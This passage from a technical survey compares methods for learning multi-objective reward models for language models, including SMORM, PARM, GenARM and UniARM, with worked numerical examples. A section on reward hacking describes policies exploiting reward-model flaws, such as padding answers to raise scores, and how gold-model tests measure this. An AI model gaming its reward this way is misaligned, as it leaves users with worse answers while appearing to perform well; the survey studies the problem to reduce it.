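Both approaches assume that the teachers share one reward function. LEMUR's teachers don't, so a teacher who picks an option only 62% of the time may be careless or may see little difference between the two options. Trust parameters could still help if several experts judged each objective, because a careless expert would no longer shrink the differences in that objective's learned reward. The scale of one objective relative to another would still be undetermined.

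*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds absolute judgements to comparisons. Its model learns a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. Comparisons alone cannot determine these, but adding judgements of whether individual responses exceed two fixed thresholds, called anchors, is enough. For several objectives, one could ask each teacher which behaviours are acceptable and which are excellent. Equal weights would then mean that going from acceptable to excellent counts the same on every objective, which users can also understand. This seems the most promising fix for LEMUR, although it was developed for a single reward.

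### What one person's comparisons can identify

LEMUR's teachers each supply a separate set of labels. The task is harder if one person judges all the objectives at once. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets this person answer that the first behaviour is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" means each behaviour is better on some objective. Learning methods usually discard incomparable pairs, even though these pairs show where the objectives conflict.

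Let δ be the list of differences between the two behaviours on d objectives, and s the standard deviation of its entries. Drago and colleagues' model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of δ |
| Second is better | Minus half the sum of δ |
| Equally good | A constant a |
| Incomparable | γ√d · s + b |

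The constant γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. With a = 0.5, b = 0 and γ = 0.5, the person has an 88% chance of preferring a behaviour that is better by 3 on both objectives. If the behaviour is better by 3 on one and worse by 3 on the other, the person has a 70% chance of calling the pair incomparable.

The probabilities depend on δ only through its sum and its spread. Drago and colleagues prove that the learner can identify the total utility of each behaviour, up to the usual constant, if the comparisons are sufficiently varied. What it can learn about the separate objectives depends on how many there are.

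With two objectives, some ambiguity remains about labels and scale. If a behaviour is worth (3, 1), the learner may estimate its value as (1, 3), because the answers don't identify which objective is which. It may also estimate the value as (2.5, 1.5) and γ as twice its true value. In that case, a user who asks for weights of (0.9, 0.1) gets the policy that is best for (0.7, 0.3). Every policy the learner finds is still optimal for some true weighting, but those weights all lie between 0.25 and 0.75, so the ends of the front may be missing.

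With three objectives, infinitely many reward functions fit the answers equally well. For example, the differences (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and spread, so the answers don't show whether the third objective got worse or stayed the same. The policy for equal weights is still correct because it depends only on the sum, and policies for nearly equal weights are still Pareto optimal. But if a policy is for one learned objective alone, another policy may beat it on all three true objectives by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective, even if the learner has the right scale.

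These ambiguities remain however many answers of the same kind the learner collects. Resolving them requires either queries about one objective at a time, which LEMUR effectively uses by giving the teachers different roles, or separate scores for each attribute.

Finding the best fit is also difficult. Two behaviours are incomparable when the first is much faster but much less safe, or much slower but much safer. Halfway between these extremes, they are equally good. The loss for the answer "incomparable" should therefore be low at both extremes and high in the middle, which is impossible for a convex function. Drago and colleagues prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss, so training can stop at a solution that is only locally best. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and doesn't shrink with more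 data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the overall best fit.

The model measures how unequal the differences are but not whether their signs agree, so a behaviour that is better on every objective can still score higher for "incomparable" than for "better". With γ = 1, for example, a behaviour that is better by 6 on one objective and by 0.5 on the other scores 3.25 for "better" and 3.89 for "incomparable". A suitable γ prevents this for two or three objectives, but with more than three, no value of γ that meets the basic requirements does.

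### How many comparisons it takes to learn the weights

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, assume that the person always names a winner. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights the learner doesn't know. They state that the number of comparisons needed to approximate the Pareto front within an error ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is on the order of

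d log(1/δ)/ε²,

where d is the number of objectives. For three objectives, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 900, ignoring constants. They also give a lower bound that grows as d/ε², so no method could do much better in the worst case.

The result has three further assumptions: the possible weights lie within a limited range of directions, no two behaviours differ by more than a fixed amount, and the differences between behaviours vary in all d directions. If speed and energy use always rose together by the same amount, for example, no comparison could separate their weights.

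The proof treats the problem as logistic regression with the differences in vector rewards as inputs, so the learner must already know each behaviour's score on every objective. It estimates the person's weights, as in Cao and colleagues' work on hidden preferences, and doesn't show how to learn a vector reward, despite the paper's title. Without the scores, the learner could infer no more about the separate objectives from these answers than from overall ratings. A learner that has the scores could work out which of the behaviours are on the Pareto front without asking anyone. The formula is therefore best read as the number of comparisons needed to learn one person's weights on known objectives.

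### Starting a bandit from old comparisons

Developers often have comparisons before they deploy a system but get numerical ratings from users only afterwards. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents warmPref-PS, a bandit algorithm that uses both. It has a single objective, but it accounts for raters of varying competence. Each arm has known features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ.

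Two numbers describe a rater's competence. Deliberateness, β, is the inverse of the temperature T. When one arm seems better by 0.1, a rater with β = 10 picks it 73% of the time, and one with β = 5 picks it 62% of the time. Knowledgeability, λ, measures how close the rater's idea of the weights is to θ, with a typical error of 1/λ per weight. Collecting more comparisons averages out careless mistakes, but not those of a misinformed rater, who keeps repeating them.

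The algorithm starts with a broad probability distribution over θ and updates it with the old comparisons using Bayes' rule. In each round it draws one set of weights from the current distribution, picks the arm that would be best under those weights, observes a numerical reward and updates the distribution again. This is Thompson sampling, with the old comparisons providing a better starting distribution. The numerical rewards also help determine the scale of θ, which can't be determined from the comparisons alone when β is unknown.

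Exact updates are too hard to compute, so the practical version finds the θ that best fits a randomly perturbed copy of the data. It adds noise to the observed rewards, drops each old comparison with probability one half, and shifts the starting distribution at random. The fit also includes a penalty of λ²/2 times the squared distance between θ and the rater's estimate of it. A small λ keeps this penalty low, so the learner can depart from the rater's view once the observed rewards conflict with it. Each additional rater would add more terms, with their own λ and β.

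Agnihotri's theory gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons the algorithm needs. For two arms that seem equally good at first, identifying the better one with 95% confidence takes about 2.9/(β × gap) comparisons, where the gap is the difference in reward. If the rater picks the better arm 73% of the time, that is three comparisons. But the derivation assumes that all the answers favour the better arm, and three such answers in a row happen only 39% of the time. If some answers can favour the worse arm, building up a lead of three takes about six comparisons on average.

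The regret bound is not very informative for small datasets. With 50 equally likely arms and 20 comparisons, each arm has a 45% chance of never appearing in the data. In this example, the bound allows a loss of at least 45% of the assumed reward range in every round.

In simulations the algorithm did much better than that. Agnihotri used 50 arms with six features each and ran every method for 300 rounds. Even with five comparisons from a mediocre rater (β = 5), warmPref-PS had 25% to 50% less regret than the baselines, which included Thompson sampling without the old data. Five comparisons involve at most ten of the 50 arms, so most of the benefit must come from the shared features. More comparisons and more competent raters reduced regret further.

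The algorithm stayed ahead when Agnihotri gave it the wrong λ or β, when it had to estimate β from the comparisons, and when the simulated rater always chose the arm it estimated to be better. These tests all used synthetic data in which rewards really were linear in the features. Each simulated rater was also equally competent in every comparison, while a real rater may know much more about some kinds of arm than others.

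## Training a reward model on choices and attribute scores together

LEMUR keeps objectives separate by getting feedback on each one from a different teacher. Developers of language models mostly have comparisons in which one person weighed all the qualities of the answers together. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that these comparisons don't show which qualities decided the choice. If the winning answer was both more accurate and longer, a reward model may learn to reward accuracy, length or both.

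People can score each response on several attributes instead of choosing between responses, but good scores are scarce. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore train one reward model, SMORM (Joint Single and Multi-Objective Reward Model), on both kinds of data.

### What the attribute scores contain

Most of SMORM's attribute scores come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that Nvidia released. It contains two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity and verbosity describe style, so a higher score on them isn't necessarily better.

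The project needed about 1,000 raters and discarded roughly half of their ratings. Agreement among the remaining raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The five scores also contain less information than five independent ones would, because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94.

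A reward model can learn to predict these scores by minimizing the squared error. A predicted helpfulness of 3 then means a mostly helpful answer for any prompt, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can only be compared between responses to the same prompt.

### One network with two heads

SMORM passes the prompt and response through a language model and takes the last layer's output, a long list of numbers f, as its features. Two linear heads read the same features. The first computes one overall score, and the second computes one score per attribute. Training adds two losses:

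−log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) + Σ_k (m_k − r_k)²,

where s is the first head's score, m_k the second head's prediction for attribute k, and r_k the human score. Each term is an average over its own dataset, and the two datasets need not contain the same responses.

Suppose the first head scores the winner of a pair 1 point higher than the other response, which adds 0.31 to the loss. If the second head predicts (3, 3, 4, 2, 2) for a response that people scored (4, 3, 4, 2, 1), that adds another 2. Training on both errors changes the shared network, so the attribute scores also affect the features that the first head uses.

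Zhang and colleagues use the trained model in three ways. SMORM-F uses only the first head's score, SMORM-L takes the mean of the attribute scores, and SMORM-M averages the two heads.

The plain mean in SMORM-L is a questionable choice because it gives complexity and verbosity the same weight as correctness. Nvidia's instructions for raters include a question that needs only a yes or no. The one-word answer "No" gets (4, 4, 4, 0, 0), and a full sentence with the same content gets (3, 4, 4, 1, 2). The sentence has the higher mean, 2.8 against 2.4, although it is less helpful. A long, sophisticated answer that is entirely wrong could get (1, 0, 4, 4, 4), which averages 2.6, also higher than "No". For their own 70-billion-parameter model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used weights of 0.65, 0.8, 0.45, 0.55 and −0.4. With those weights, "No" scores 7.6, the sentence 6.7 and the wrong answer 3.05.

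SMORM-M has the same scale problem as LEMUR, described in the last section. Attribute scores stay roughly between 0 and 4, but Bradley-Terry scores are unbounded, and in one Nvidia model they ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. If the scores from SMORM's first head also vary much more than those from its second, SMORM-M will rank responses almost exactly as SMORM-F does.

### Reward hacking and the gold model

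Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of doing what people wanted. For example, if the reward model has learned that people usually choose longer answers, the policy can raise its score by padding its answers. The more strongly training pushes the policy towards high scores, the more it benefits from such flaws.

Measuring this requires a better measure of quality than the reward model that the policy is exploiting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the usual test. A "gold" reward model labels the comparisons in place of people. A second reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels, and a policy then maximizes the proxy's score. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy is hacking the proxy.

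The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The standard measure of pressure is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original policy's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.0 for n = 405. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO instead applies pressure by changing the policy itself in small steps.

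Attribute scores might make reward hacking harder because padding a response raises its verbosity but not its correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity separately can learn to distinguish it from quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in image generation. When the only reward was for including the requested objects, the model often drew them in simplified compositions with no background. Adding a reward for human preference produced richer scenes.

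However, an average lets a policy make up for a bad score on one attribute with good scores on others. A second reward can also have its own flaws. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) suggests that weak reward models are easier to hack, because policies can exploit superficial features that these models happen to score highly.

### A test on unfamiliar prompts

Zhang and colleagues used Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as the policy and as the basis of every reward model. They trained SMORM on Skywork80K, a collection of comparisons, and on the HelpSteer2 scores for responses that also appear in Skywork80K. The prompts for the policy came from a different collection, Unified-Feedback. They used 20,000 of these prompts for PPO and another 1,000 for evaluation and best-of-n. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

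They compared SMORM with four alternatives:

- a single-head model trained on comparisons alone
- ODIN, which corrects for length by training separate scores for quality and length
- GRM, which regularizes the reward model by also training it to generate text
- two separate models, one for comparisons and one for attributes, whose scores they combined

| Reward model | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
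|---|---|---|
| Single head | Poor; answers became more complex and verbose but otherwise worse | Better than with two separate models |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell as n increased |
| Two separate models | Rose steadily, above ODIN and GRM | Above ODIN and GRM, but below the single head |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Highest | Highest |

Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves instead of numbers, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. Under best-of-n, ODIN and GRM did worse than the plain single head they were meant to improve on. The separate attribute model also lowered performance there, which fits the idea that a weak reward model does harm. SMORM used the same attribute scores without this drop, so sharing a network seems to matter.

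They repeated the test with reward models based on Mistral 7B. The single head and GRM no longer showed clear signs of hacking, so the failures on unfamiliar prompts may be mainly a weakness of very small reward models. However, SMORM's lead over GRM was larger than on familiar prompts. When the reward models had also learned from Unified-Feedback, under PPO the gold scores for the single head and GRM rose and then fell, while SMORM's kept rising.

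Unlike in the usual test, the gold model here did not label the training comparisons, so its scores may not reflect the preferences of the people behind Skywork80K. The gold score could then fall even as the policy learns what those people wanted. This matters less for the familiar prompts, because there the proxy and gold models learned from the same collection.

A second judge, GPT-4o, supports the results on familiar prompts. On 500 prompts, it preferred answers from the policy trained with SMORM-F to those from the policy trained with a single head in 71% to 76% of cases, and to those from the policy trained with GRM in 66% to 70%. But its instructions included level of detail as a factor to consider, which may favor longer answers. Zhang and colleagues reported no such comparison for unfamiliar prompts.

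During PPO, scores on all five attributes rose with SMORM-F as the reward model, but only complexity and verbosity rose with the single head. However, these scores came from SMORM's own attribute head, which shares its features with the reward that the policy was maximizing. Independent attribute scores would be better evidence.

The Gemma test also leaves out ensembles, a common remedy. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes how they combine several reward models so that a policy can't exploit the flaws of just one, and notes that using a shared network with several heads reduces the computation they need. Comparing SMORM with a model that has several heads, all trained on comparisons, would show whether the attribute scores help or only the additional heads do.

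### How much better the scores become

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each reward model prefers the better of two responses on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench, which averages the accuracies for ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Trained on 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 scores, SMORM-F reached 71.0% on Gemma 2B, compared with 64.2% for a single head and 69.5% for the best version of GRM. On Mistral 7B, the figures were 77.8%, 68.5% and 76.4% respectively. With 400,000 comparisons and a larger set of attribute scores written by GPT models, SMORM-F led the best GRM by only 0.3 points on Mistral.

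The attribute head improved more. On Mistral with the smaller dataset, SMORM-L scored 79.9%, against 66.0% for a model trained on attributes alone. Part of this gain must come from the additional 40,000 comparisons. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues derived the comparisons from the attribute scores themselves, so SMORM had no extra human judgments. On a 3B model, accuracy rose from 51.3% to 56.8%, still close to the 50% that guessing would achieve.

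Joint training also changed the attribute head's scores on another benchmark, RM-Bench. In its "normal" pairs, both responses have the same style but one contains errors. A model trained only on attributes gave both responses the same correctness score on average, and the differences between their complexity scores had a variance of 1.29 even though the styles matched. After joint training, the better response scored 0.43 higher on correctness, and the variance of the complexity differences fell to 0.11.

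The verbosity score, however, seems to have stopped measuring verbosity. Joint training made the better response score 0.30 lower on verbosity in the "easy" pairs, where that response is the more detailed one, and 0.33 higher in the "hard" pairs, where it is the concise one. Unless Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign without saying so, anyone who used this score to ask for shorter answers would get longer ones.

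### A 7B model against a 70B model

In the main comparison, a 7B SMORM scored 89.0% on RewardBench and Wang, Dong and colleagues' 70B model scored 88.8%. Sampling error alone is about half a point with this many pairs, so the 0.2-point difference is well within chance and the result is better described as a tie. That is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size. The smaller model was better at ordinary chat and worse at safety and reasoning.

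Both models used the HelpSteer2 scores, but SMORM also had 40,000 comparisons. It reused the comparisons to train a gating network, which sets the attribute weights for each prompt. Unlike reward models that take a preference vector as input, the network doesn't consider what the user wants. The gating network matters a lot, because SMORM-L scored only 79.9% on the same data with a plain mean. Zhang and colleagues didn't add a gating network to a model trained on attributes alone, so joint training may explain only part of the 89.0% score. The 70B model also had tuned weights, but they were the same for every prompt.

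The 70B model was also out of date by the time of the comparison. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had already reached 92.4% with the same attribute scores and a newer 70B model. They also collected comparisons of the same pairs of responses, with a note of whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. This let them test choices and scores against each other on equal terms:

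| Training of the 70B model | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| All five attribute scores | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with clearer wins counting more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness, then ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons with clearer wins counting more | 93.7 |

Training on both choices and attribute scores gives the best result, which supports the idea behind SMORM. The two complement each other partly because a five-point scale is coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But after training on helpfulness scores, training on choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which SMORM uses, brought no improvement, and choices helped only when the loss gave more weight to clearer preferences.

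Helpfulness alone also did slightly better than all five attributes, so the benefit of SMORM's second head might come from having absolute scores at all rather than several attributes. Training SMORM with only the helpfulness score would settle this. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen et al., 2026) takes another approach to absolute quality by predicting a distribution over ratings, and reports that accuracy improves by 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models.

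### The theorem that links the two heads

SMORM-F ignores the attribute head when it scores a response, yet it did about as well as SMORM-M. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If s is the first head's score and m the mean of the attribute scores, then for every response

m ≥ c · s − ε.

The constant c is larger when attribute scores tend to rise with the overall score, and ε is a slack term. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high overall score guarantees a decent attribute average, and that this guaranteed minimum rises with the overall score.

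That second conclusion is true but doesn't show that the response is better. Suppose c is 0.5, ε is 1, and the attribute scores are measured from their mean. A response with s = 3 must average at least 0.5, and one with s = 1 must average at least −0.5. The first could still average 0.6 and the second 1.4.

The proof also gives an upper limit, because it shows that m is always within ε of c · s. The order of the averages is therefore certain once the overall scores differ by more than 2ε/c, which is 4 in this example. Whether the theorem is useful for a typical pair depends on how large ε is.

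Zhang and colleagues don't estimate the slack, ε, but there is reason to expect it to be large. In the proof, ε is proportional to B/√λ, where B is the maximum length of the feature vector and λ measures how much winners and losers differ in the direction in which they differ least. If λ falls by a factor of 100, ε grows tenfold. The theorem requires λ to be above zero, an assumption Zhang and colleagues defend by noting that the features have more dimensions than are needed to represent the data. But with such features, some directions contain almost no variation, so λ will be tiny. The two heads may agree much better in practice than this limit implies, and comparing their scores on new responses would test this.

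The theorem also doesn't explain why joint training helps. Its proof treats the features as given and fits each head separately, so it would apply equally to two heads added to a network trained without attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues argue that c would be zero without a trained attribute head, but c depends on how the features relate to the attribute scores in the data, and that relationship exists even without a trained head. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared error and assumes that both lead to the same direction in feature space. This holds if the feature differences follow a normal distribution, but not in general.

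Even a perfect link between the overall score and the attribute scores would apply only to the average of the predicted attribute scores. A policy trained to get high overall scores may find responses whose attributes the second head misjudges, and a response could still have a high average with a correctness score of zero.

A second theorem states that, with enough data, training both heads together gives each a lower error than training it alone, because every label adds information about the shared network. This assumes that one setting of the network is right for both tasks. In the experiments, the advantage disappeared when one loss counted far more than the other. With a weight of 10 on the attribute loss, SMORM-F did slightly worse than an ordinary single head, and with a weight of 0.01, SMORM-L did slightly worse than a model trained on attributes alone. At weights between these,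 both heads gained from joint training.

### How much optimization the data can support

No reward model can support unlimited optimization, whichever loss it uses. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that a policy can gain from M comparisons:

σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

K is the KL divergence from the original policy, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit, and the policy may exploit the proxy's errors. In experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B, this square-root-of-a-logarithm form closely fitted the measured gains.

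For unfamiliar prompts, p is small. With 80,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, the logarithm is about 5.1, just enough to support the best-of-405 sampling in Zhang and colleagues' test. With a p of 0.0001, the logarithm is 2.8, and sampling more than about 45 responses no longer raises the limit. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit only slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, increasing the comparisons from 40,000 to 400,000 raises the data's part of the limit by about 10%.

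In this model, attribute scores for the same responses wouldn't raise the limit on the policy's gain. The proof limits the gain to the reward of the best relevant response in the data, so even perfect knowledge of those responses could only bring the policy closer to that limit. But Aouad and colleagues treat the rewards of different responses as independent. A real reward model can learn from some responses what makes others good, and SMORM's attribute scores are meant to improve this generalization.

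## A reward model that takes the desired trade-off as input

SMORM's overall score reflects one fixed balance of qualities, so a policy trained to maximize it gives every user the same trade-off. Lin, Jiang and colleagues built *PARM*, a reward model that takes the user's preference vector as input. As a larger language model generates text, PARM scores each possible next token, and these scores steer the larger model without changing its parameters.

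### Scoring each token

An ordinary reward model scores finished responses, so it is poorly suited to choosing the next token. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) describes two workarounds. One applies the reward model to unfinished text, although it was trained to score only complete responses. The other generates a continuation for each candidate token and scores the results, which is slow. Transfer-Q, a method of the second kind, took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens with a 7B language model and a 7B reward model.

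GenARM's reward model is itself a language model. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a response's reward is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with the rewards multiplied by a small constant, so the model learns to give higher probabilities to the responses people prefer. The combined system then chooses each token with probability proportional to

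p_base(token) · p_reward(token)^(1/β),

where p_base comes from the frozen language model and a smaller β gives the reward model more influence.

Suppose the base model, faced with a dangerous request, starts to help with probability 0.8 and to refuse with probability 0.2. A reward model trained for harmlessness scores these two openings 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so with β = 1 the system refuses 69% of the time. With β = 0.5, it refuses 95% of the time.

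Each token now needs only one pass through each model, and generating the same 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds. GPT-4 compared GenARM's responses with those of ARGS, which uses the first workaround, and preferred GenARM's in 65% of cases and ARGS's in 26%. GenARM also did about as well as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons. However, GenARM requires access to the base model's token probabilities, and the two models have to use the same set of tokens.

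Xu and colleagues prove that log-probabilities can represent any Bradley-Terry reward. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a suitable constant always turns the scores into log-probabilities. But this result applies to whole responses, and multiplying probabilities one token at a time only approximates multiplying them for whole responses.

For example, suppose both models give the first tokens A and B equal probability. After A, the base model continues with one word 99% of the time and the reward model with a different word 99% of the time. After B, both models give the two words equal probability. Multiplying the models' probabilities for whole responses would make only about 4% of responses start with A, because one of the models gives each of those responses a low probability. The token-by-token system still starts with A half the time, because the first-token probabilities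 don't reflect how the models differ on the next word.

### How the preference vector changes the reward model

To handle several objectives, Xu and colleagues train a separate reward model for each. They multiply the base model's probability for a token by each reward model's probability raised to the power w_i/β, where w_i is the user's weight on that objective. With three objectives, three reward models have to run for every token.

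PARM uses one reward model whose parameters depend on the weights. Computing billions of parameters from two or three numbers would be impractical, so PARM builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves a large weight matrix θ₀ unchanged and adds the product of a tall, narrow matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. PARM puts a small square matrix W between them:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · W(w) · A,

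where s is a constant. In the experiments, B has eight columns and A has eight rows. If θ₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain 65,536.

W consists of two 4×4 blocks. One is the same for every user and captures what the objectives have in common. The other is a weighted sum of 4×4 matrices, one per objective, with the user's preferences as the weights. The preferences therefore affect each large matrix through only 16 numbers.

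Lin and colleagues prove that, for fixed B and A, varying a full eight-by-eight W can produce changes in 64 independent directions, compared with eight if only its diagonal can vary. This helps when many preferences have to share the same B and A, but not when there is a single preference, because ordinary LoRA could learn the product of B and W directly. In their safety test, hypervolume fell from 113.4 to 101.8 with a diagonal W, and to 104.4 without the shared block.

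### Training on random preferences

PARM repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random preference vector w.
2. Compute the reward model's parameters for w.
3. For each objective, take a batch of pairs with labels for that objective and compute the Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Multiply each loss by its weight, add the results, and adjust B, A and the parts of W to reduce the total.

Lin and colleagues note that minimizing such a weighted sum gives a Pareto-optimal solution. That solution is Pareto-optimal for the training losses, but it may not be for the helpfulness and harmlessness of the responses.

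The difference matters most when the labels conflict. Suppose response X is more helpful and response Y is less harmful. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the total loss for this pair is lowest when the model gives X a 70% chance of being better, which means X's scaled reward is 0.85 higher than Y's. At equal weights, the two responses tie. The weights therefore work like shares of a vote and put the objectives on a common scale, which LEMUR's separately learned rewards lack. However, the loss ignores how large the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness are, so X and Y tie at equal weights even if X is only slightly more helpful and far more dangerous.

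*UniARM*, a successor to PARM by Xie, Ban and colleagues, adds a loss that accounts for how much two responses' scores differ. Existing reward models score both responses on every objective, and the response with the higher weighted total wins. If X scores 3 on helpfulness and −5 on harmlessness, and Y scores 2 and 4, Y wins at equal weights. In the safety test, the extra loss raised UniARM's hypervolume from 123.5 to 129.2 and its mean inner product from 3.23 to 3.58. Xie and colleagues present the loss as a way to reduce overfitting, but the mean inner product is itself a weighted total, so training on weighted totals should raise it. The loss also requires numerical scores, which comparisons alone don't provide.

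*Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) handles conflicting labels differently. It trains image generators instead of language models, and during training the generator receives as input whether an image won, lost or tied on each objective. If image X is more beautiful and image Y matches the prompt better, the generator learns to favor X under the condition "win, lose" and Y under "lose, win". After training, a user can request a win on every objective.

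Jang and colleagues measured how often each trained generator beat the original one, averaged over six automatic measures. When they trained only on conflicting pairs, their method won 77.0% of the time and standard DPO won 59.0%. When they trained on randomly chosen pairs, the win rates were about 81% and 67%. Part of the gain comes from extra information, because their method had five labels per pair and DPO had one. Four of the six measures also supplied training labels. On the other two, their method led DPO trained only on pairs without conflicts by 3.7 and 0.1 points.

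### Comparison with specialist models

Lin and colleagues compared PARM with GenARM and with two methods that train a specialist copy of the language model for each objective. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the specialists' parameters according to the user's weights, so only one model has to run. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, instead combine the specialists' outputs. Their method, MOD, raises each specialist's token probability to the power of the user's weight for that objective and multiplies the results, so every specialist has to run for every token. They acknowledge that combining outputs token by token may lower the quality of the responses.

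Averaging the specialists' parameters doesn't average their behavior. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small two-layer network. Averaging scales both layers, so a specialist with a weight of one half contributes only a quarter of its original effect. In the paper's example with three objectives, no average of the specialists gives the best policy for the preference vector (0, 1/3, 2/3).

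Like rewarded soups, PARM averages parameters. Its preference-dependent block is a weighted sum, so the parameters for weights (0.5, 0.5) lie halfway between those for (1, 0) and (0, 1). But PARM uses such mixtures during training, whereas rewarded soups trains each specialist separately and mixes them only afterwards.

The safety test used Alpaca-7B as the base model, and all the reward models and specialists started as copies of it. They learned from 8,000 examples labeled separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Lin and colleagues tried 11 preference vectors and scored the responses with two existing reward models. Xie and colleagues later repeated the test and added UniARM.

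| Method | Hypervolume, original test | Mean inner product, original test | Hypervolume, repeat | Mean inner product, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 |

In the original test, GenARM had the second-best hypervolume but the worst mean inner product. It could produce good trade-offs, but often not the ones that matched the given weights, probably because its two reward models learn separately and their scores can have different scales. In their own safety experiment, Xu and colleagues let the exponent on harmlessness go up to 5 and the one on helpfulness only up to 1. Lin and colleagues used exponents that sum to one, which may have put GenARM at a disadvantage. Still, having to find the right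 scaling by trial and error is a drawback that PARM's joint training avoids.

PARM's mean inner product was also closer to GenARM's in the repeat. It was 54% higher, compared with more than three times as high in the original test, mostly because GenARM did better. PARM's lead in hypervolume changed less, from 14% to 12%. The repeat limited responses to 512 tokens instead of 1,024, but it isn't clear whether that explains the change.

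UniARM beat PARM with the same number of trainable parameters. It computes one set of features for all users, then scales and shifts each feature by amounts that depend on the preference vector, instead of mixing small matrices as PARM does. Xie and colleagues argue that PARM's separate matrices let the objectives interfere with each other. UniARM reached a hypervolume of 123.5 even without its extra loss, so the new design accounts for most of the improvement.

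### Steering larger models and three objectives

A small reward model can also steer a language model that would take too much compute to train. Lin and colleagues used the 7B reward models from the safety test to guide Alpaca-65B. PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.73, compared with 114.76 for GenARM and 96.57 for a version of MOD with small specialists. The mean inner products were 3.46 for PARM, 1.81 for GenARM and 2.94 for MOD.

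They did not train a 65B model for comparison, so these results don't show how much quality is lost by using the shortcut. Xu and colleagues tested this with a single objective. Their 7B reward model closed more than 70% of the gap between a 70B model fine-tuned only on example responses and the same model after further training with DPO. With a 7B base model, it did better than DPO.

Lin and colleagues' other test had three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They used reward models with 1.1 billion parameters to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and tried 36 preference vectors.

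| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Seconds for 512 tokens | Trainable parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD with small specialists | 42.92 | 0.92 | 58.98 | 4.59 |
| GenARM | 44.38 | 0.93 | 48.39 | 4.59 |
| PARM | 82.12 | 1.42 | 38.96 | 1.53 |

PARM's hypervolume is 85% higher than GenARM's here, and its mean inner product is 53% higher. In a similar test by Xie and colleagues, where 7B reward models guided a 13B model, these leads were only 22% and 13%. Sharing one model between the objectives may therefore help most when the reward models are very small, although the two tests also used different base models and values of β.

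### Why one reward model isn't three times as fast

PARM runs one reward model where GenARM runs three. In a test by Lin and colleagues, generation took 38.96 seconds with PARM and 48.39 with GenARM, a speed-up of 1.24 times. This is less than the speed-up they describe, which is a factor equal to the number of objectives.

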